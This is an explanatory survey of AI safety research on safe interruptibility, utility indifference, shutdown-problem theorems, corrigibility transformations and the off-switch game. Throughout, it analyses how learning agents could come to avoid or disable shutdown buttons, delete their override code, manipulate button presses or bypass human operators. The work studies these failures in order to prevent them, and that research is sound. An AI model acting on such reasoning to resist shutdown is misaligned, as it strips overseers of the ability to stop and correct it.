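# Safe interruptibility: its limits and its relation to corrigibility

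## What was proved about safe interruptibility, and on what conditions

An artificial agent that learns by trial and error is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not, in the limit of unending experience, change what it learns to do when nobody interrupts it. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) with one that its designers picked. Orseau and Armstrong formally defined the property in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They proved that one standard learning algorithm already has it, that another gains it after a small change, and that even an idealised agent that no computer could run can have it.

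Safe interruptibility is one part of corrigibility, which also includes helping with correction and shutdown, not deceiving or manipulating the operators, and keeping the means of correction working. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) gives the narrower aim, which is that an agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, whatever interruptions it has already experienced.

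Newspapers at the time wrote about Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) called that description misleading because installing a kill switch is not technically difficult. An engineer can cut the power to a robot regardless of what it has learned. The hard part is training the robot not to learn to keep people away from the switch, and the 2016 theorems concern only this. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, uses "interruptibility" more broadly to mean operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent that cannot tamper with the controls.

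### The robot that stays indoors

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It tries to find the policy with the highest value, meaning the expected sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward one step away is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

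In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward for that trip. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of only 0.5, which gives the robot more reason to stay in and sort. The human only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the learning algorithm can't distinguish the effect of the interruptions from a lower value for bringing in boxes.

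Deleting every episode that contains an interruption can fail as a remedy because it can bias the agent toward actions that lead to interruption, as Armstrong showed with a small counterexample. An agent can choose action b, worth γ/2, or action a, worth γ/3. Action a leads at random to either a good branch or a bad one. Suppose the operator interrupts every time the agent reaches the bad branch, and those episodes are deleted. The only remaining episodes with a are those that reached the good branch, so the estimated value of a doubles to 2γ/3. The agent then switches to a and is interrupted more often. The bias remains even if the operator interrupts with a constant probability slightly below one.

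Another remedy, the forerunner of utility indifference, compensates the agent for what it loses when interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong instead changed where the interruption appears in the model.

### An override inside the agent

The interruption scheme in "Safely Interruptible Agents" has three parts. The initiation function I maps the history so far to a number between 0 and 1, for instance 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff or when a signal arrives from the operator's remote control. The interruption policy determines what the agent does during the override, such as stepping back or stopping all motion. θ is a number between 0 and 1 that caps the probability of an interruption and may change over time. At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and otherwise follows its own base policy.

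θ is the probability that a button press takes effect, not the probability that somebody presses the button. Orseau and Armstrong treat both θ and I as part of the agent rather than its environment. In the first version of the warehouse story, going outside leads to a shutdown half the time, so the shutdown is a consequence of going outside. In the second, the robot goes outside and, when it rains, follows somebody else's policy for a while, but the rewards for carrying boxes don't change. An algorithm can learn the original task from such a history if it keeps the consequences of an action separate from which action the robot happened to take.

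The definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures that start at time t from the same history, which the agent produced while subject to interruptions. Neither future contains interruptions. The agent follows the optimal policy in one and its base policy in the other. The base policy is safely interruptible in the strong sense if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of values of θ that rises to 1 and for which the gap in value between the two futures shrinks to zero. The weak version requires only that the gap, averaged over all the steps so far, shrink to zero. Both versions are asymptotic, so they don't guarantee that the gap will be small by any particular time.

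### Two states and three algorithms

An example with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5 is enough to show which agents are not safely interruptible. In state 1, the agent can take action b, which gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it in state 1, or action a, which gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a again gives a reward of 1, but an interruption may force the agent to take b, which gives no reward.

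Without interruptions, the best policy is to take a every time, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With θ = 0.5, the first step gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 0.5, which is discounted to 0.25. All later steps together add at most 0.5, so the policy is worth less than 1.75. Taking b in state 1 forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that counts the interruptions therefore learns to choose b, so it stops entering state 2 and is never overridden again. Raising θ makes this worse, since at θ = 1 the upper bound on the value of always taking a falls to 1.5.

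This agent collects the most reward possible given the interruptions, but it fails even the weak version of the definition because it stays 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum at every step.

Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, ends up in the same place. It keeps a table Q of estimated values, one for each pair of state and action, and after each step it moves the entry for the pair just tried towards

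reward + γ × Q(next state, the action the agent actually takes next).

In state 2, the agent is often forced to take an action that earns zero reward. That reward feeds into Sarsa's estimate of the value of going there, so Sarsa learns to stay away. Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including the overrides.

Q-learning moves the entry towards

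reward + γ × the largest Q available in the next state.

The forced action still lowers its own entry in state 2, but the entry for the action leading to state 2 depends on the best action there, which still gives a reward of 1. The estimates in state 1 go to 2 for a and 1.9 for b, so the agent keeps choosing a. This is off-policy learning, in which the algorithm learns about the best policy whatever the agent actually does. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. Safe Sarsa, their repair for Sarsa, changes only the next action used in the update. It draws that action from the base policy, which the agent would follow if nobody interrupted it, instead of using the action actually taken. Safe Sarsa is then also safely interruptible in the strong sense.

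*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the Q-learning result to any modification of an agent's actions, including modifications that depend on the agent's whole policy. It also showed that an on-policy algorithm with the same update as Safe Sarsa reaches the same end point as Q-learning. Whether an agent ignores an override therefore depends on the equation its algorithm solves in the limit, rather than on whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. If the override does not appear in that equation, the agent ignores it.

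Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm, including policy search, can easily be made safely interruptible. Policy search tries out whole policies and keeps those that score well. Langlois and Everitt proved that when such a search uses only the total reward collected, as evolution strategies do, its solution is the best policy given the overrides, which creates an incentive to avoid them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test worlds for learning agents, classes policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as algorithms that are not safely interruptible unmodified but can sometimes be made so with a simple change. Nobody in this line of work has shown that such a change always exists.

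### An agent for every computable world

Q-learning and Sarsa need strong assumptions about the world, so Orseau and Armstrong also studied an idealised agent from earlier work by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. This agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments, meaning worlds where a program could compute the next observation from the actions so far. It acts optimally for the first world on the list that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. An override cannot mislead it about which world it is in, because in each candidate world the observations depend on the actions taken, not on who chose them.

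The guarantee here is the weak, averaged one, so the agent may never stop doing badly at some steps, provided the share of such steps shrinks toward zero. Exploration causes some of these lapses. By the millionth step, the agent starts a burst of random actions about once every 2,000 steps, and each burst lasts about 14 steps.

Orseau and Armstrong offered the theorem as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It does refute the claim that every such agent would resist, but the agent in the proof plans as if it will always carry out its own policy. An agent that could foresee its own override, and still wanted to maximize its reward, would be in the same position as the agent that settles for 1.8.

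### The conditions

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has written a correct reward function. If the reward is wrong, the theorem still holds, but the agent converges on the best policy for the wrong reward. For example, if a robot earns reward for speed and knocks over shelves on its way, stopping it each time will, by design, not teach it to avoid the shelves, so the operator will have to keep stopping it. Langlois and Everitt identify a related drawback: algorithms that ignore changes to their actions also fail to detect and avoid damage to themselves.

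The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that the second assumption lets the agent recover from every mistake. Without that assumption, they consider an agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world, including random ones. If its true world never offers permanent near-maximal reward, then with probability one the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach its own destruction. The latter would be a severe handicap for a capable agent. This result does not carry over directly to the 2016 theorem, which covers a narrower, deterministic class of worlds, but its cause does. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*,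 restate that cause for general environments, saying that to learn an optimal policy in the limit, an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, even irreversible ones. The idealised agent does this through its random bursts.

Cohen and colleagues note that an agent in a trap counts as acting optimally, because the optimal policy would do no better from there. Safe interruptibility also ignores the loss from entering the trap, because it compares two futures that both start from the agent's existing history.

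The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while the share of random choices falls to zero. If one of the available actions blocks the signal from the button, the agent has to keep trying that action too, though ever more rarely.

Endless exploration is also why the button must sometimes fail. If a press at the cliff edge always worked, the agent would never find out what its own actions do there, and its estimates for that state could stay wrong permanently. So θ, the chance that a press takes effect, has to stay below 1 and rise slowly. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an early proposal for a rival method, singled out this dependence on a slow enough schedule. For Q-learning, Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that is θ = 1 − 1/√n in its simplest form, where n counts visits to a state. For the idealised agent, they give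 θ = 1 − 1/log(t+1), where t counts all steps and the logarithm is natural. These schedules give the following values of θ.

| Visits (n) or steps (t) | 1 − 1/√n | 1 − 1/log(t+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 93% |

Under the logarithmic schedule, θ takes about 10^43 steps to reach 99%. A machine that took a million steps a second would need roughly 10^30 years. With the exploration rate that Lattimore and Hutter had used, the schedule would have been 1 − 1/log(log t), which gives 62% after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong found that unsatisfyingly slow and raised the exploration rate to get the faster logarithmic schedule. They also left open whether θ can grow faster still while keeping some guarantee of convergence.

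For Q-learning, the theorem also allows θ = 1 − c′/√n for any c′ above 0 and up to 1, and c′ = 0.01 makes the button 99% reliable from the first visit. But a smaller c′ makes the agent explore less. In the worst case, the operator presses the button on every visit to a state. Suppose that state has four actions, and neither the override nor the agent's current best guess would pick one of them. With c′ = 1 and exploration at the highest rate the proof allows, the agent can expect to try that action between three and four times in a million visits. With c′ = 0.01, the expected number is about 0.04. The guarantee in the limit holds in both cases, but reaching it would take impractically long. El Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the slow schedules are meant for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may be enough in practice. That seems right for a button that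 people seldom press, though it hasn't been proved.

Orseau and Armstrong show that the optimal policy is safely interruptible for any θ, including θ = 1, where every press of the button works. In many cases, designers can therefore let Q-learning or Sarsa finish learning, freeze the resulting policy and only then install the override. The problem of unreliable buttons concerns agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. Orseau and Armstrong regard this as the real issue, because such agents have to adapt to a changing environment. Yet their proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume an environment whose rules stay the same, so the theorem does not fully cover the case that motivates it.

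*Safely Interruptible Agents* does not address scheduled interruptions, which it suggests may need a completely different solution. A robot that is stopped every night at 2 a.m. should put down what it is carrying beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to. The theorem also does not cover the moment when control returns to an agent with memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) found more collisions in simulated drones at that moment.

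### Several learners at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues asked what happens when more than one agent is learning. Their first example is two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes the wheel and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never takes over. Each time Adam brakes, both cars lose time, but he does not brake when Bob's car is very close because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate so that Adam won't brake. Adam's controls still work, but he no longer dares to use them, even on snow. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm of the 2016 kind would not prevent this, because Bob's car is learning from interruptions to Adam's car.

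The old definition does not fit the multi-agent setting either, because it measures an agent against the optimal policy, which depends on what the other agents do. Most learning algorithms are also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore dropped optimality and defined dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires that exploration never stops, even as θ rises to 1, and that each update of an agent's estimates, given the current estimates, state and action, does not depend on θ.

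Safe interruptibility holds for joint action learners, which see what every other agent did and keep a value for each combination of actions, as long as they use an update like that of Q-learning, but it fails for independent learners, which track only their own actions. The proof uses a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and score a point if they match. Suppose the second agent currently favours 1, and interruptions also force it to pick 1. When the first agent picks 0, it scores only if the second picks 0 while exploring and is not interrupted. This happens with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the exploration rate and θ is the probability of interruption. At ε = 0.1, this is 5% with no interruptions and 0.5% at θ = 0.9. The first agent cannot see why 0 now scores less often, so it learns a lower value for 0, as if the game itself had changed.

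Independent learners recover the property if a signal shows, at every step, whether any agent was under an override, and if they leave those steps out of their learning. This differs from the deletion Armstrong warned against, in which an episode is removed because of where it ended up, so bad outcomes go missing from the record. Here the override acts on the choice of action, before the outcome occurs, so once the state and actions are known, the outcome has no effect on whether a step is kept. The deletion can still remove almost all the data. If operators constantly try to override ten agents, and each agent obeys with probability 0.9, only one step in ten billion is left to learn from.

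## Agents that foresee the shutdown button: utility indifference, corrigibility and the shutdown problem

If an agent knows about a shutdown button and can work out that a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, it may disable the button before anybody presses it, even if it has never been interrupted. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Interruptibility* that safe interruptibility only changes what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not cover such an agent.

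Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, added that an advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to preserve it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints later MIRI writing, gives a similar example. Suppose an agent pursues one goal until somebody presses a button, then switches to another. If it can edit its own source code, it will delete the lines that make the switch, because it can better achieve its current goal without them.

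### A planner that leaves out its own override

Yudkowsky had in mind algorithms that repeat what worked last time and avoid what didn't. The idealised agent in the 2016 paper plans ahead, and Orseau and Armstrong proved that it can be safely interruptible too, so foresight alone does not make an agent resist interruption.

Hudson (2026) replies in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the 2016 approach works only if the agent's model of the world contains neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signals. This is slightly too strong about the signals, since the agent may well observe that somebody has pressed the button. But its model leaves out how the press affects its own actions. As long as the agent plans as if the press had no effect on them, it has no reason to stop people from pressing the button, but a robot that can study its own wiring might discover that the effect exists.

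Koen Holtman, a systems architect who has written several papers on corrigibility, defends the 2016 design as correct and general, but he criticizes the paper for not relating the design to existing criteria for corrigibility or discussing how to build the interruption mechanism. Holtman's own designs make the agent plan in a counterfactual world where the button does nothing. On this view, the designers choose the false assumption deliberately, and it keeps the agent from foreseeing a shutdown when it plans.

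That answers the objection about foresight better than the one about self-inspection. An agent that plans as if the override did nothing sees no gain or loss in deleting it, so it would have a reason to delete the code if doing so freed a little memory.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Utility indifference changes the agent's goal but leaves the button in its model of the world. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turned against humanity. A capable AI would take control of the detonator before turning. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan.

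Armstrong makes the AI indifferent by picking an event that sets off the explosives and adjusting the AI's utility in the worlds where that event happens. The adjustment subtracts the average utility of those worlds and adds the average utility of worlds with the same history in which the event does not happen. The two averages are then equal, so the AI gains nothing by making the event more or less likely. The designers don't need to understand the AI's goal or define what counts as turning against humanity.

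Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied a variation of this to a shutdown button. Their agent takes an action a, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. If nobody presses it, the agent's utility is U_N, which scores its normal task. After a press, its utility is U_S, which rewards shutting down, plus a compensation

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

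where E means the expected value. The first term pays the agent what it would expect to get without a press. The second takes away what it expects to get from the shutdown itself.

Giving the agent a fixed reward when the button is pressed would not be enough. If the reward is too low, the agent will spend resources to prevent the press. If it is too high, the agent will spend resources to cause one, and might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press the button. Even a reward that makes the agent indifferent at the start will stop doing so when the agent's prospects change, for instance if it wins a lottery.

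Suppose a robot gets a utility of 10 for completing its task and 0 for being shut down. There is a 50% chance that somebody presses the shutdown button, and disabling the button lowers the robot's utility by 1. In a second version, cutting the button's wire raises its utility by 1, perhaps because the wire is in the robot's way.

| Action | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
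| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10 |
| Disable it at a cost of 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Cut the wire and save 1 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

Without compensation, disabling the button gives the agent a utility of 9, and leaving it alone gives 5. With compensation, disabling it still gives 9, but leaving it alone gives 10, so the agent no longer has a reason to disable the button. It has no reason to protect the button either. If cutting the wire saves 1, the agent will cut it, because that gives 11 rather than 10.

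### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues set four criteria for corrigibility. The agent should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. Finally, it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

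MIRI welcomed the 2016 paper as "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility", but safe interruptibility meets only part of the first criterion. An agent that learns as if overrides didn't exist will tolerate them but won't assist with them. It has no reason to repair a broken button or to build an override into a machine it designs. It may also deceive its operators for reasons unrelated to interruptions.

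Safe interruptibility does better on the narrower requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. These require the agent to shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause the command, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. In the limit, a safely interruptible agent meets all of these requirements except the one about successors.

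The compensated agent fails that requirement as well. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for the heavy machinery on a construction site. It will not sacrifice any performance on its task to make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. Lowering the score for a failed shutdown does not help because the compensation cancels the penalty. If U_S gave −100 for a shutdown that failed because the agent had cut the wire, the compensation would be 11 − (−100) = 111, and the agent would still end up with 11. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which can lead them to take bad gambles.

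The utility indifference proposal also gives the agent an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss decides whether the task is worth 10 (heads) or nothing (tails). An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of the task given no press is 10, and the agent also receives 10 as compensation when the button is pressed on tails. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that its operators shut it down.

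This works only if the agent can influence the button. Armstrong recommended using an event like a quantum measurement, partly because its probability would stay constant, but the probability that an operator presses a button can change.

Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, and Holtman argues that their approach failed because it lacked such reasoning. The compensation should depend on what the agent would have received in the same situation if nobody had pressed the button. After tails, the agent would have received nothing, so it gains nothing from the arm. Holtman also stresses that Soares and colleagues showed only that one approach fails, not that corrigibility is impossible.

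The agent's indifference to keeping the button working seemed harder to fix, because the method relies on the refund to balance the two cases. It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into staying easy to shut down. If this took priority over everything else, the agent could waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that its button works.

### Three theorems about preferences

Soares and colleagues considered agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how much of the difficulty remains under weaker assumptions. He defined the problem as designing agents that shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently.

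The first theorem concerns an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability of one, or try to cause a press, which raises it. Its choice affects nothing else. Thornley makes six assumptions, in which a "lottery" means a set of possible futures with their probabilities:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what other options it has.
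- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next step, and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between prospects that the agent values equally makes no difference to it.
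- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what happens after it. The proof treats each of the three actions as a lottery between being shut down and carrying on. These lotteries differ only in their probabilities, so the agent picks the one most likely to produce the outcome it prefers.

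An agent could still avoid the conclusion by having no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows why this would be rare for an agent that has no gaps in its preferences, an assumption called Completeness. For example, an agent might discover zero to five facts in either a short or a long life, and always prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six, so it has a reason to influence the button in at least 30.

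According to the third theorem, patient agents will sacrifice something they value to influence the button. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and does not care whether it shuts down immediately or after a step in which it discovers nothing. Then it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. More patient agents will give up more, but a very impatient agent is not very useful.

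The first theorem does not apply to a safely interruptible learner because the learner violates Backward Induction, though only with respect to the override, since it does not predict what it will get after the button is pressed. Thornley doubts that an agent could violate this assumption and still be useful, since it wouldn't think even one step ahead, but the safely interruptible learner does think ahead about everything else. It resembles MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in this respect. Thornley considers MuZero easy to shut down because it doesn't know that people can do so and has no way to stop them, whereas the shutdown problem concerns agents that know they can be shut down. The theorem does not apply to compensated agents either, because they violate a different assumption, Option Set Independence.

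Designers could also train an agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training and later build a decoy button, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

### Does the difficulty imply catastrophe?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that, without further premises, the first theorem does not support the claim that people would struggle to shut down an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He does not dispute the theorem's proof.

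An agent that prefers to keep running may still prefer to stop when somebody asks it to, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that carrying on could end very badly. An agent that cares about human wishes would also distinguish obeying a request from defying it, which violates Thornley's assumption that attempted manipulation does not matter in itself. To argue from the theorem to catastrophe, one would have to show that future agents will badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, even when people state them emphatically. Thornley argues only that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want.

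Thorstad is right that the theorem alone cannot establish this. But his reply does not show that agents will defer. Whether they do depends on how much they care about human wishes and how much they trust the person at the button.

Thorstad's other complaint is that proposed solutions reduce performance. His example is Thornley's later proposal, which gives up Completeness. The agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, so it never prefers a longer life to a shorter one. In a small test world where pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, an ordinary learner will often press it to collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length presses it only half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers. Since the button in this test postpones a shutdown, some of that loss is unavoidable if the agent is not to resist shutdown. The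 loss is harder to justify where the operators would want the agent to keep working.

Hudson agrees that the proposal can reduce performance and adds that it does not ensure corrigibility. An agent that compares only histories of the same length treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. It could therefore put effort into what it would do after a shutdown command, even if the command was almost certain to stop it.

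### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own proposal is meant for agents that know people can shut them down or change their goals. It turns an existing goal into a corrigible one in four steps:

1. Make the agent care only about its reward for the current step, and set that reward to the long-run value that the original goal would assign to the action. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before the action takes effect. It no longer needs to survive to collect later rewards, but actions that protect the original goal still score well.
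2. Let the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal at no cost. Paying to disable the button is then a waste.
3. Score every action as if the agent were going to refuse, whether or not it does. Refusing now brings no advantage.
4. Add a small bonus δ for accepting.

The reward for an action is therefore Q(action, refuse), plus δ if the agent accepts, where Q is the long-run value under the original goal. The values below use the numbers from the earlier example and δ = 0.1.

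| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does the task and accepts a shutdown if one comes. It also has no reason to manage the news. It gains nothing from an arm that presses the button on tails, because its score is calculated as if it refused the shutdown and carried on with a task worth nothing. Thornley's worry that impatient agents are useless does not apply in the same way, since the agent's reward for a single step already includes a long-run prediction.

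Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, in the sense that the chance of an update through an approved channel never changes which actions are best. The proof requires that the original goal place no value on which goal the agent has. Hudson also proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first request for an update, provided that an action's effects don't depend on the agent's goal. In practice, the agent would have to learn to predict what happens when it refuses an update. Hudson suggests that accepted updates should take effect only some of the time during training, much as button presses must sometimes fail in the 2016 scheme.

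Hudson acknowledges that the method does not discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so doesn't lower its score, so designers must make sure that blocking always lowers it. In the earlier example, if cutting the wire raises the score by 1, cutting it and accepting shutdown scores 11.1, and the transformed agent cuts the wire just as the compensated agent did.

An extended version lets the agent refuse updates to the agents it creates as well as to itself, and subtracts a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating agents that are not corrigible. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work and suggests starting with those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Soares and colleagues had warned against penalties of this kind because they give an agent a reason to look for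 harmful actions that the definition misses.

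## The off-switch game and operators who can be misled

Safe interruptibility and utility indifference both aim to make shutdown irrelevant to what the agent wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked instead for a reason the agent would allow it. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants, so when the human presses the off switch, the robot learns something about its own goal.

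The robot is considering one action and moves first. It can take the action immediately and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the human its plan and waiting for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

A human who knows the action's value and never errs will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than acting directly or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result depends on the link between the press and the action's value. If presses were random, deferring would only mix the results of acting and switching off, so the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of the two.

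A safely interruptible agent, like the robot that keeps knocking over shelves, learns nothing about its goal from being stopped. The robot in the off-switch game would take a press of the off switch as evidence that the human cares about the shelves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the two results complementary, since theirs concerns when the best policy allows a shutdown, while the result on safe interruptibility concerns when shutdowns don't disturb learning.

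### When the robot trusts itself more than the human

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot assigns probability p to +10. Acting has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p). If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring has an expected value of 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10(p − e).

| Robot's confidence | Act | Defer to a faultless human | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
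|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

At 60% confidence, the robot defers to either human. At 95%, it still defers to the human who never errs but bypasses the one who sometimes errs. Its behavior toward the fallible human changes at 80%, where the two are equally likely to be right.

Bypassing the human is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

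Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if presses were random. If the robot has no uncertainty, σ² is zero and only the second term remains.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, by Wängberg and colleagues (2017), describes the same trade-off. A robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain defers too much to be efficient.

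### Wrong models and finished learning

The theorem assumes that the robot has a sound model of the human's preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the robot can lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands when this assumption fails. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot serves a human whose reward function only the human fully knows.

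In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chance. The human knows the risky option's value and advises the robot. But the robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it score the −50 as +54. A faulty robot always takes the risky option, because it scores both 2 and −50 above 1. This produces −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects a loss whatever advice they give.

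Adding a shutdown command does not help, since the faulty robot ignores that too. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can advise the safe option and shut the robot down if it tries the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a route around the place where the button works, the faulty robot will take it.

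Carey concludes that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works. The 2016 override comes closer to that standard because it does not depend on a correct reward function.

Deference can also disappear without a programming error, because the robot defers only while the human knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide. For the robot at 60% confidence, finding out for certain whether the action is good would be worth 6, compared with 4 for deferring to the human who errs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference therefore depends on where the robot can get its information, as well as on how well calibrated its confidence is.

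The MIRI article *updated deference* adds that if a robot expects to learn enough about people's preferences later, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot believe that it can't learn those preferences from people's behaviour, but that belief would also remove its reason to defer to them.

This loss of deference may be harmless if the robot has learned people's preferences accurately. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, defended this view against Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that a robot whose final model gave people 99.9% of the achievable utility would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts would. He added that it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the right one from the start. Yudkowsky replied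 that any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle far from human values. The robot would stop deferring once it expected that further evidence was not worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain.

They disagree mainly about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. If it could, Russell's reply fails, because a robot with a wrong model will bypass the switch as readily as one with an accurate model, and the robot with the wrong model is the one people need to switch off.

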